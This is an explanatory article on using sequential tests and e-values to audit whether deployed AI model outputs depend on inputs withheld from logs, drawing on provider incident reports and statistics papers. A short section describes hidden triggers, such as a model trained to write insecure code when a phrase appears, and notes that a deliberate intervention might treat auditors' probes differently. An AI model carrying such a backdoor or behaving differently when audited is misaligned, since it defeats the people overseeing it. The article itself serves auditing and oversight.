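# Sequential testing for auditing whether model outputs depend on inputs withheld from logs

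## What audit logs leave out and what a sequential test does

An audit log records what a deployed AI model received and produced, so that an auditor can inspect it. Companies keep these logs to investigate complaints, and some regulators now require them. An auditor can use a log to explain an answer only if the log includes everything that shaped the answer, and many logs are incomplete. Sequential testing is a family of statistical methods that can help an auditor test whether a model's outputs depend on inputs missing from the log. The auditor queries the system one call at a time and stops once there is enough evidence, while keeping the risk of a false accusation below a limit chosen in advance.

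On 16 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's own words. The new line instructed the model to keep its text between steps to 25 words and its final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. If a log from those days held only a programmer's request and the model's answer, it would omit the instruction, and an auditor would find somewhat worse code with nothing in the log to explain it.

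The missing line is a hidden input, meaning anything that reaches the model, or that the system carries over from earlier calls, and that the audit log lacks. Ordinary randomness is not a hidden input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then draws one at random, as Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), so two identical calls can give different answers even when nothing is hidden. Because one odd answer proves very little, the auditor has to compare many answers with the reference distribution, which is the spread of answers that the logged inputs alone should produce.

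No published study appears to run a complete sequential test of whether a model's outputs depend on inputs withheld from logs. The parts of such a test exist separately in statistics, in work on verifying how providers run their models, and in external audits of systems.

### How hidden inputs reach a model

Whether an input is hidden depends on the log. For example, a system prompt is hidden if the log omits it, but not if the log reproduces it word for word.

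| Possible hidden input | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider or the application places standing instructions ahead of the user's text. |
| User memory | Software picks stored facts about the user and pastes them into the prompt. |
| Retrieved documents | A search step finds passages and adds them to the prompt; a log may keep the search query and drop the passages. |
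| Routing or fallback | A load balancer or a safety filter sends the call to a different server or a different model. |
| Caches | The system reuses work or conversation history from earlier calls, and a fault can drop part of it. |
| Other requests in the batch | The server processes several users' requests together, and the make-up of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. |
| Agent scratchpad | A model that works in several steps writes notes to itself and reads them back at the next step. |

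A chatbot's memory can add a lot of text to the model's input that a chat transcript leaves out. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, described Lita, a companion chatbot that they ran for about a month with nine colleagues. For every reply, the software gave the model up to eight entries from a store of the bot's observations about itself, and up to two entries on each of four aspects of the user's behaviour. A log of messages alone would contain none of that text. The design documents would not have been a safe substitute for a log either, because two of the three memory layers had never merged new observations with old ones as intended. The merging step did not work because the software split text at spaces, and the Japanese entries had none.

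### Accidents and decisions

Most of the well-documented cases are accidents. On 5 August 2025, a fault at Anthropic began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much more text at once. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and, after a routine change to load balancing, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The routing was also "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. A separate fault in the same weeks sometimes corrupted the choice of the next word, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations. Anthropic reported that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

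An accident can also remove material from a model's input. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a session left idle for more than an hour would lose its older reasoning once, when the user came back. A bug made the software keep discarding older reasoning at every later turn. Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April. A log of the whole conversation would have been misleading, because it would have included reasoning that the model no longer received. The hidden input was a setting, left over from earlier in the session, that controlled what the system discarded.

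Withholding can also be deliberate. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests for help building frontier language models. In the original system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the company wrote that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user"; Willison (2026) quoted the passage before it disappeared. The methods it named were changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters behaviour through a small set of trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, and apologised after researchers protested (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Such requests now go to a less capable Opus model, according to the changelog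 of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The replacement is still a routing decision, but a log can now record it. When the filter declines a request, the developer receives a response with a refusal marker and the policy area concerned, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, records which model served each generation, according to its *Fallbacks* documentation page.

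Someone can deliberately change a model's behavior without the provider intending it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's review process.

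These accounts come largely from the providers themselves, after users noticed something wrong or the company disclosed it. They give no estimate of how common hidden inputs are. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a company could apply hidden changes to one political party or even one person and withdraw them quickly, leaving outsiders with little chance of knowing. The Fable episode supports the claim that this is technically possible, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it. A deliberate intervention, unlike a bug, might treat an auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. A statistical test can detect that outputs depend on something outside the log, but not whether anyone intended it.

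### What logs have to contain

The main legal duty in Europe comes from Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the product reaches the market, and let the organisations using the system monitor its operation. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, which concerns regulated products. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the times of use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not mention system prompts, memory or routing, and its text alone does not settle whether an inserted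 instruction is an event relevant to risk.

Researchers and practitioners have proposed logging more. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that the trail include identifiers for prompt templates, decoding settings (which control how the system draws words), the configuration of retrieval and tools, and any guardrails. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* takes the examiner's perspective and proposes that an organisation should be able to rebuild one real case on demand, including the input, the output, the model identifier, the governing system instructions, the key settings and the sources the outcome relied on. An organisation that met that standard honestly would have logged most of the rows in the table above. Batch composition and cache state would probably still be missing,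 and Ojewale and colleagues expressly do not aim to preserve every low-level setting.

Tamper-proofing protects only what the software recorded in the log. The usual method is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, a short fingerprint calculated from that entry's data. If somebody later alters or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match, and an auditor who recalculates the chain will notice. But an instruction that the software never recorded has no entry, so its absence does not break the chain. Ojewale and colleagues describe the timeline as "complete relative to the stored log". Unless trusted hardware attests to what actually ran, somebody has to test separately whether the log includes all of the model's real inputs.

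### False alarms, missed detections and sample size

A statistical test checks whether data contradict a claim called the null hypothesis. Here, that claim is that outputs do not depend on hidden inputs once the logged inputs are fixed (the next section makes this precise). The auditor can raise a false alarm, which wrongly concludes that the log omits an input that affects the outputs, or miss a detection by failing to reject the null hypothesis when it is false. The false alarm rate, written alpha, is the largest probability of a false alarm that the auditor will accept, commonly 5%.

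The figures in this invented example are calculated, not measured on any system. Suppose the reference distribution puts a cautionary note in half of all answers to a certain question. The auditor sends the question 20 times, with each query called a probe, and decides beforehand to reject the null hypothesis if 15 or more answers carry the note. If nothing is hidden, the auditor still rejects it 2.1% of the time, which is a false alarm. If an unrecorded instruction raises the rate of cautionary notes from 50% to 70%, the auditor misses it 58% of the time. With 100 probes and a threshold of 59 notes, the false alarm rate is 4.4% and the chance of a miss falls below 1%.

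Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of probes needed to detect it. At an alpha of 5%, an auditor needs roughly 40 probes for an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 50% to 70%, but more than 600 for a shift from 50% to 55%. Rare effects also take many requests to detect, because the auditor must first encounter them. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, as the routing error did at the start, an auditor needs about 370 independent requests for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. At 0.03%, the number is about 10,000, although an auditor who can guess what triggers the intervention could need far fewer.

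### Looking after every query

Such a test usually produces a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. With an alpha of 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less. This limits the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis to 5% if the auditor fixes the number of probes beforehand and tests the results once.

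Few auditors want to wait for all 20 probes when each query costs money and the results arrive one by one. Suppose the auditor instead recalculates the p-value after each probe and stops the first time it reaches 5% or less. Five notes in the first five answers are enough (3.1%). If the test hasn't rejected by then, seven in eight are enough, later nine in eleven, then ten in thirteen. Each threshold on its own keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%. But the auditor now raises a false alarm if the count crosses any of them, and the chances of a first crossing add up to 9.9%. A single look after the twentieth probe carried a risk of only 2.1%, because it gave chance just one opportunity to produce a false alarm.

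The more often an auditor checks the results, the higher the chance of a false alarm. For normally distributed measurements and a standard two-sided test at 5%, checking after every observation gives a false alarm rate of about 19% after 10 checks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. The rate keeps rising toward 100%, so an auditor who can continue indefinitely will eventually conclude that the outputs depend on withheld inputs even when they don't.

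A sequential test limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run rather than at each look. The crudest version divides the 5% limit equally among the planned looks, so with 20 looks the auditor rejects only when the p-value is at or below 0.25%. The total probability of a false alarm then cannot exceed 5%. In the example, the earliest possible rejection now comes after nine notes in nine answers, and rejection at the last look takes 17 notes in 20 answers instead of 15. This stricter threshold misses more weak effects, but strong effects still end the test early. If the hidden instruction put a note in every answer, the auditor would finish after nine probes.

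Dividing the allowance equally works only when the auditor knows the number of looks in advance. Anytime-valid methods do not require this. They keep the false alarm rate at or below alpha however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops, even if the auditor stops because of the data seen so far. The total number of probes, called the stopping time, is not known at the start. If the auditor runs out of money before reaching the threshold, the evidence so far was too weak for an accusation, but the log may still be incomplete.

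### What the auditor can reach

What a test can establish depends heavily on the auditor's access. A customer or outside researcher can usually only query the system through the same interface as other users. They can compare answers between accounts or times of day, but they have no independent source for the reference distribution and cannot keep the hidden parts of the system fixed while testing.

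An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can replay a logged call, running it again from its recorded inputs to see whether the logged answer is a plausible result. Anthropic's engineers did a small version of this for the fault that depended on batch size. They ran the suspect code on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results, and reported the discrepancy to the team behind the compiler for its specialised chips. For a closed model, the copy has to come from the provider whose log is being audited, so the auditor must rely on that provider to supply a faithful one.

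Sometimes the auditor already suspects a particular hidden input and can compare the outputs with and without it. Anthropic found the 3% drop this way, by removing lines from its own product's system prompt and rerunning the evaluations. The comparison is direct and easy to interpret, but it covers only the inputs that somebody thought to vary.

The deepest access is to the system's internal state, such as memory stores, caches, routing records and the model's activations. Ikeda and Ishikawa needed the write logs and the source code to find that Lita's memory had not been working, because the problem had not shown up in users' ratings. Finding a hidden input this way does not show how much it changed the answers. Such access can also be incomplete, and using it can change how the system behaves. During the 2025 incidents, privacy controls at Anthropic limited which user conversations its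 engineers could read, and one of the bugs behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

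## The hypothesis under test

To test whether a log is complete, an auditor first has to state the question as a claim about probabilities. Let X be the logged inputs of a call, H all other inputs, which are hidden from the auditor, and Y the output. X includes the user's message, plus the system prompt, settings and retrieved documents if they are logged. Ordinary sampling randomness is not part of X or H. Y can be a whole answer or one feature of it, such as whether it includes a cautionary note.

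The null hypothesis is that Y is conditionally independent of H given X:

P(Y | X, H) = P(Y | X)

If the null hypothesis holds, someone who knows the logged inputs X can't predict the output Y any better after learning the hidden input H. H and Y may still vary together across a system's traffic, as long as X accounts for the link. Suppose a chatbot mostly stores facts about people who ask medical questions, and it adds more cautionary notes when answering those questions. Users with stored facts will then see more notes overall. The null hypothesis is false only if the same medical question gets a different distribution of answers with the stored facts than without them.

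### The size of a violation

Conditional mutual information, written I(Y;H|X), measures how much the hidden input tells about the output once the logged inputs are known:

I(Y;H|X) = average of log [ P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X) ]

The average is over the calls in the system's traffic. The result is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. *Dynamical-VAE-based Hindsight to Learn the Causal Dynamics of Factored-POMDPs* (2024) derives an equivalent form, which averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the distribution of outputs given X and H and the distribution given X alone. The quantity is never negative and is zero exactly when Y and H are conditionally independent given X in that traffic.

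In the invented example from the previous section, 50% of answers included a cautionary note when the model received only the logged inputs, and 70% did when it also received an unrecorded instruction. Suppose the provider adds the instruction to a random half of the calls. A forecaster who sees only the question should give a 60% chance of a note. Their average log loss, a standard penalty for uncertain or wrong predictions, is 0.971 bits per answer. A forecaster who also knows whether the instruction was present has an average loss of 0.941 bits. The difference is I(Y;H|X), about 0.030 bits or 0.021 nats. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) applies the same interpretation to training data, where I(Y;H|X) is the extra log loss of a student model that sees only the visible context when the demonstrator also had private information.

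I(Y;H|X) depends on how often the hidden input varies as well as on how strongly it affects the output. If the provider adds the instruction to only 1% of calls, I(Y;H|X) falls to about 0.0012 bits, although the affected users see the same change as before. An average over all traffic can therefore look negligible even when a few users get quite different answers.

It also depends on the question. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), which analyses how much an agent's outputs reveal about its private state, shows that the dependence cannot exceed the uncertainty left in the output once the record is known. For a yes-or-no question that gets the same answer 99% of the time, this caps I(Y;H|X) at 0.081 bits, whatever the hidden input contains. A question that always gets the same answer cannot reveal a hidden input. Reducing a long answer to a single feature, such as the presence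 of a note, can also lose information but cannot add any.

### Hidden inputs that never change

If the provider adds the instruction to every call, H has only one value, so Y is conditionally independent of H given X, and I(Y;H|X) is zero. But 70% of answers carry a note when the logged inputs alone should produce 50%. I(Y;H|X) is also zero when X fully determines H, even if H affects the answers. If a safeguard like the original one in Claude Fable 5 always made the same hidden change for a given request, H would never vary for that request.

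The null hypothesis therefore has to cover every value H could take, including its absence, and not only those that occur in the traffic. Under this stronger null, the output follows the reference distribution for every logged input, whatever the hidden input is. An auditor can measure a constant violation by its divergence from the reference distribution, which is 0.119 bits per answer for the shift from 50% to 70%. An auditor who can switch the instruction on and off can instead make H vary and calculate I(Y;H|X) for the experiment.

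### Why reading the log is not enough

Suppose an auditor only reads the log and sends no probes. The log shows 1,000 calls with the same question, and 600 of the answers carry a cautionary note. Very different systems could have produced it:

| System behind the log | I(Y;H\|X) |
|---|---|
| The model receives nothing hidden and adds a note with probability 60%. | 0 bits |
| A hidden coin flip on each call decides whether the model receives the instruction, which raises the chance of a note from 50% to 70%. | 0.030 bits |
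| The model does no sampling. A hidden number between 0 and 1, set afresh on each call, produces a note whenever it is below 0.6. | 0.971 bits |

All three systems give the same distribution of logged inputs and outputs, so a longer log would not distinguish them. The same problem arises for any random output Y, because there is always a fixed function f and a noise variable U, independent of X, such that f(X, U) has the same distribution as Y. The null hypothesis is true if U is sampling randomness and false if U is a hidden input, but the log looks the same in both cases.

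An auditor therefore has to define the difference between sampling randomness and hidden inputs. Here, sampling randomness means random draws that the system makes afresh on each call, independently of the user, the time and all other calls, and uses only to pick an output from the model's calculated probabilities. Any other unrecorded influence belongs to H. A random seed calculated from the user's account number is a hidden input, even if the answers look random. The make-up of a batch is also a hidden input, because it depends on other people's requests. An auditor may treat such small influences as harmless, but this requires a null hypothesis with a tolerance.

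The order of calls can give a passive reader some evidence of a hidden input. If one hidden coin flip governs two calls in a row, both answers carry a note 37% of the time, compared with 36% if the calls are independent. An auditor would need thousands of pairs to detect the difference. Longer-lasting hidden states, such as the sticky routing at Anthropic in 2025, leave clearer clusters. But a lack of clusters doesn't rule out a hidden input, because one that changes independently on every call leaves none.

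### No general test of conditional independence

Even if the provider disclosed H for every logged call, a general test would be impossible. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) considered tests that use all three variables and keep the false alarm rate at or below alpha for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. They proved that no such test has power (the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false) above alpha against any violation, at any sample size. With an alpha of 5%, such a test would detect a violation no more often than an auditor who ignored the data and rejected at random one time in 20.

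Suppose that 1,000 logged calls all have different prompts. Calls with a disclosed memory entry carry cautionary notes 70% of the time, and calls without one carry them 50% of the time. The memory entries may have caused the difference. Or the model may respond only to the prompts, and some small detail of wording that leads to more notes may happen to occur in the calls with memory entries. Each prompt appears once, so the auditor never sees the same prompt with and without an entry. A test that avoids false alarms when the model responds only to the prompts must therefore also fail to detect when the entries caused the difference. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (He and Sutherland, 2026) describes the same problem for numerical data, where the dependence can lie in the last digits of the conditioning variable.

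The difficulty extends to violations that aren't tiny. Shah and Peters showed that some violations are well separated from every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis. Compared with any one of those distributions, such a violation changes the probability of some event by about 4 percentage points or more. Ordinary independence, without a conditioning variable, doesn't have this problem, because an auditor can shuffle the values of H among the calls and see how often chance alone produces an association as strong as the observed one.

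The proof requires a continuous conditioning variable, but prompts are text and so discrete. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021) closed most of this gap in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. They showed that the difficulty depends on how rarely the same conditioning value recurs, and gave an upper limit on the power of any valid test when repeats are unlikely. In a log of 1,000 prompts drawn evenly from a billion possibilities, the chance that any prompt appears twice is about 1 in 2,000. Real prompts are less evenly spread, with short greetings recurring often, but long conversations almost never recur.

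When prompts don't repeat, an auditor can group similar ones and shuffle H within each group. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, showed that this can work even with groups of two, provided that the distributions hardly change within a group. Kim and colleagues constructed a case without such smoothness in which the method's false alarm rate comes arbitrarily close to 100%. Smoothness is a risky assumption for language models, because adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse the answer. Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements*, also restored testability by requiring that similar conditioning values give similar distributions. Their version of the impossibility result concerns conditioning variables that can take values arbitrarily close together, so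 it doesn't apply directly to text.

### Waiting longer does not help

Many sequential tests eventually reject any false null hypothesis with probability 1 because they can keep collecting data, but collecting more data does not solve the problem here. Waudby-Smith, Kennedy and Ramdas (2023), in *Distribution-uniform anytime-valid sequential inference*, proved a sequential version of the impossibility. If an anytime-valid test controls false alarms across all the distributions that satisfy conditional independence, it has no useful power against any violation, however late it is allowed to start. This result does not follow directly from Shah and Peters's theorem, because a sequential test has more chances to reject both true and false null hypotheses.

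Waudby-Smith and colleagues also built a test that works under narrower assumptions. It predicts each of the two variables from the conditioning variable, then checks whether the prediction errors are correlated. The predictions have to improve quickly enough as data accumulate. In a simulation with continuous monitoring, the false alarm rate of the ordinary version by Shah and Peters rose steadily above 5%, while the sequential version stayed below 5% and had power near 1 after 10,000 observations. An auditor who lacks H can't run either version, because both need the value of H for every call.

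### Three ways to make the question testable

An auditor who sends probes has an advantage over someone with only a log, because the auditor can send the same prompt as often as the budget allows. Shah and Peters pointed out that when the conditioning variable takes only a few values, a separate ordinary test at each value is enough. For an auditor, each prompt is one such value, but the conclusion covers only the prompts sent. The auditor still needs something to compare the answers with, and there are three ways to get it.

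| What the auditor does | What the null hypothesis becomes | What the auditor has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains the reference distribution, for example from a trusted copy of the model | Live answers follow the reference distribution | The copy matches the model, settings and software that the provider claims to run |
| Sets H at random | Answers follow the same distribution whichever value of H the auditor chose | The auditor really controls H, and changing it alters nothing else |
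| Sends the same prompts in situations where H may differ, such as two accounts | Answers follow the same distribution in both situations | H does differ, and no other cause of different answers differs with it |

By comparing outputs with a reference distribution, the auditor can test for dependence on H without observing or guessing it. The comparison also catches an instruction that the provider adds to every call. Statisticians usually make conditional independence testable with a closely related approach called Model-X, which assumes that they know the distribution of one of the two variables given the conditioning variable. Conditional independence is symmetric, so the auditor can use the distribution of outputs given logged inputs instead of the distribution of hidden inputs given logged inputs.

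The test's weak point is that its reference may be imperfect. If a copy of the model gives slightly different probabilities from the deployed one, a good test will eventually detect the difference and reject, even if nothing is hidden. Collecting more data makes this false alarm more likely. He and Sutherland showed this with car insurance prices, which they shuffled so that the null hypothesis was roughly true. Two existing sequential methods raised false alarms nearly every time when they had to estimate the distribution they relied on. He and Sutherland's own method did much better, but they can't guarantee exact control of false alarms when the distribution is an estimate.

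If the reference is exact, however, an auditor can in principle detect any difference. Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, worked out when a sequential test can keep the probability of a false alarm below alpha and still reject every violation with probability 1. The condition is that there is a countable list of events (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) such that each violation makes at least one event more likely than the null hypothesis ever allows. The theorem concerns independent observations from an unchanging distribution and does not mention language models, but it applies easily to repeated probes with one prompt. The possible answers form a countable list, and if the live distribution differs from the reference, at least one answer must be more likely than the reference allows. Ramdas also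 derives tests of whether two samples come from the same distribution, which cover the comparison of two accounts. The theorem puts no upper limit on the number of probes, and detecting a very small difference could take more than any auditor can run.

If the auditor sets H at random, no reference is needed, because the distribution of H is known by design. Comparing accounts or times of day requires the least access but is the most prone to error. If both accounts have the same hidden instruction, their answers will match and the auditor will not detect it. If the provider updates the model between two sessions and announces the change, the answers may differ without any hidden input. The auditor also has to send identical prompts, because Shah and Peters's impossibility result covers the comparison of two conditional distributions and so applies to two accounts' ordinary logs, which contain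 different prompts.

### Hidden inputs and hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a rare pattern within the logged input that changes the model's behaviour. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular phrase. The phrase is in the log, and the unusual behaviour comes from the model's weights. Given X, Y depends on no other input, so the null hypothesis is true. A replay on a faithful copy of the model would produce the same insecure code, and the test would correctly find no hidden input.

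This doesn't make the model safe. Even a complete log containing every trigger may not help an auditor recognise one, because the phrase might look harmless, and an auditor who never sends it will never see the behaviour. Finding triggers, though, means searching for unusual inputs, and the chance of success depends on how rare they are.

Some systems combine a trigger with a hidden input. With Anthropic's original safeguard for Fable 5, the topic of a request was the trigger, and any change the safeguard made to the prompt was a hidden input. The null hypothesis is false if the change affects the answers, because the same request would produce a different distribution of answers without it. If Anthropic had instead trained the deployed model to respond differently to the topic, and supplied that model as the reference, the null hypothesis would have been true.

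### State that exists and state that affects outputs

The null hypothesis, I(Y;H|X) = 0, can hold even when a system stores a lot of information outside the log. A cache may save computing time without changing the output, and a memory entry about a user's birthday may have no effect on the answer to an arithmetic question.

*Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes a design for AI systems in which a single saved state, S, holds everything the system retains from its interactions with a user, who can inspect and edit it. The paper's requirement, "nothing persistent outside S", applies only to variables that can affect the distribution of future outputs. S must include every such variable that is persistent and interaction-specific. Fresh random draws and temporary calculations within a step may stay outside S, but an unlogged cache may not if it carries information from earlier interactions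 that can change later answers.

Park and colleagues express the same idea as a condition on histories. If two histories leave the system with the same saved state, every possible continuation must lead to the same distribution of behaviour. Replacing the saved state with the audit log gives a version of the null hypothesis for whole conversations. To check their original condition, they propose saving the state and the model's parameters, restoring both in a fresh process and giving the same next input. With the same random draws, the restored system should reproduce the next state and the raw scores from which it picks its words. Comparing those scores removes sampling randomness but requires access to the system's internals. The condition is a design requirement, and they have built only a small implementation that tests some of its principles.

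The condition covers every continuation, which is more than any finite set of probes can check. Hidden state can also have no effect until later turns. The Claude Code bug of March 2026, for example, could do more damage on later turns as more of the older reasoning disappeared. An auditor who checks only the next answer could miss this, so for systems with memory, Y sometimes has to be a series of answers.

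## How evidence accumulates and when the test stops

An auditor who has a reference distribution can test it by betting against it. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each probe, bets on the answer at odds that would be fair if the null hypothesis were true. In that case, no betting strategy makes money on average, so if the money grows a lot, the reference distribution is probably wrong about the live system. The amount of money measures the evidence, and the auditor stops the test when there is enough. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues trace the idea to the 1930s in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (2022), although most of the methods for complicated null hypotheses date from after 2017.

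### A bet on one question

In the earlier example, the logged inputs alone produce a cautionary note in 50% of answers, and an unrecorded instruction raises this to 70%. Call an answer with a note A and an answer without one B. After each probe, the auditor multiplies the evidence by the probability of the answer with the instruction, divided by its probability under the reference distribution:

factor for A = 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4

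factor for B = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

If nothing is hidden, A and B are equally likely and the average factor is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the instruction is active, the average factor is 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.16, so the bet favours the auditor.

If the first four answers are A, A, B and A, the evidence goes from 1 to 1.4, 1.96, 1.18 and 1.65. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis once the evidence reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 5%. Eight A's in a row give only 14.8, so the auditor needs nine, which give 20.7. With one B among the answers, the auditor needs 11 A's, with two B's 12, with three 14, and with four 15. These thresholds are much stricter than those for repeated p-values, where five A's in five answers were enough.

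### Why the false alarm rate holds

The threshold of 1/alpha comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Ville's inequality applies to any nonnegative quantity M that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given everything seen so far, is never more than its current value:

P(M ever reaches 1/alpha) ≤ alpha

To prove the 5% limit, suppose the auditor stops when the evidence reaches 20 or after n probes, whichever comes first. Stopping is the same as placing no further bets, which multiplies the evidence by 1 from then on, so the game stays fair and the expected evidence at the end is at most 1. The final evidence is at least 20 in every run that reaches the threshold and at least 0 in all other runs. If the probability of reaching the threshold were above 5%, the expected evidence would be above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. The argument works for every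 n, so the 5% limit also holds for a test with no maximum number of probes.

In the example, an auditor who checks the evidence after every probe has a 1.5% chance of a false alarm within the first 20 probes, compared with 9.9% using repeated p-values. If the auditor kept probing forever, the chance would rise to between 3.6% and 5%. It can be below 5% because the evidence can exceed 20 by a factor of up to 1.4 when it first crosses that threshold. Ramdas and colleagues call this overshoot and describe it as the main reason that Ville's inequality is slightly conservative in practice.

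The betting test lets the auditor look at the results at any time, but it is less likely to detect the instruction by a given probe than a test evaluated only at that point. When the instruction is active, the betting test detects it within 20 probes 31% of the time, compared with 42% for a fixed test evaluated once, after the twentieth probe. The fixed test ends there, but the auditor can continue the betting test, which detects the instruction within 100 probes more than 90% of the time.

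In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists that Ramdas and colleagues cite, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. An auditor who bets can safely stop when the results look good, provided that each bet is placed before the answer arrives. The auditor may change the bet between probes, or choose the next question based on the results so far, but may not choose the factors after seeing the answer.

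### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

Statisticians have names for the three objects in this argument.

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Each factor in the example is an e-value, and so is their product after any fixed number of probes. Unlike a p-value, an e-value is stronger evidence against the null hypothesis when it is larger. The auditor can divide 1 by the highest value the product has reached to get a p-value that is valid no matter when they check it. After nine A's in a row, this p-value is 1/20.7, or 4.8%.

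A test martingale is a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. Under the null hypothesis, its expected next value equals its current value. The evidence in the example is a test martingale. If the expected next value can also be lower than the current one, the process is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality still holds.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time. Every test martingale is an e-process, but auditors need the broader idea when the null hypothesis allows several distributions. Suppose a provider has disclosed that one of two approved versions of its model is answering, but not which. One version produces A 50% of the time and the other 55%. The auditor can run two test martingales on the same answers, one against each version, and report the smaller value. Whichever version is running, the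 reported value never exceeds the martingale against that version, so the false alarm rate stays at or below 5%. The test is slower because the factor for A against the 55% version is only 0.7/0.55 = 1.27, so the auditor needs 13 A's in a row instead of nine.

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) note in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* that for some null hypotheses every test supermartingale is useless because it can never grow. E-processes can reproduce any valid sequential test.

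When the auditor compares two exact distributions, as here, the evidence multiplies the prior odds of a hidden input. Evidence of 20 therefore means odds of 20 to 1 only if the odds were even beforehand. If only one system in 100 has such an instruction, nine A's in a row raise the probability from 1% to about 17%. An auditor who screens many systems, most of them without hidden inputs, will want an alpha below 5%.

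### How many probes the test needs

Because the evidence multiplies, its logarithm adds up. With the instruction active, each probe adds ln 1.4 = 0.336 with probability 0.7 and ln 0.6 = −0.511 with probability 0.3. The average is the growth rate:

growth rate = 0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082 nats per probe

This is the divergence of 0.119 bits per answer from the previous section, measured in nats. If nothing is hidden, the average is −0.087, so the evidence tends to shrink towards zero. Its expected value still stays at 1 because it becomes very large in rare runs.

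The test stops when the logarithm of the evidence reaches ln(1/alpha), which is 3.00 for an alpha of 5%. Wald's identity, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, makes the average total equal to the average number of probes multiplied by the average gain per probe. Therefore

average stopping time ≈ ln(1/alpha) / growth rate

For the shift from 50% to 70%, this gives 3.00/0.082, or about 36 probes. A shift from 50% to 60% has a growth rate of 0.020 and takes about 149 probes. A shift from 50% to 90% has a growth rate of 0.368 and takes about 8 probes.

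The formula slightly underestimates the average number of probes because it ignores overshoot. The last factor can bring the evidence to at most 1.4 times the threshold, so the true average for the shift to 70% is between 36.4 and 40.5 probes. The length of a single audit varies much more, with a standard deviation of roughly 28 probes. Some audits end after nine probes, while others take more than 100.

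Lowering the false alarm rate (alpha) from 5% to 0.1%, a factor of 50, raises the average stopping time only from about 36 probes to 84. Weak effects increase the number of probes needed far more, as they do in a fixed-size test.

When the auditor knows both distributions, the ratio of the two probabilities, which gave the factors of 1.4 and 0.6, has the highest growth rate of any fair bet. Maximising the expected evidence instead of its expected logarithm would mean staking everything on A at every probe, with a factor of 2 for A and 0 for B. With the instruction active, the average factor would be 1.4 instead of 1.16, but a single B would reduce the evidence to zero permanently. To reach the stopping threshold, the auditor would need five A's in a row at the start, which happens only 17% of the time. Ramdas and colleagues call this strategy "betting the farm".

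### Why no test can do much better

The average stopping time given by the formula is also close to a lower limit. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if a sequential test has a false alarm rate of at most alpha and always eventually rejects when the shift is real, its average stopping time is at least ln(1/alpha) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the null hypothesis allows several distributions, the divisor is the smallest divergence from any of them.

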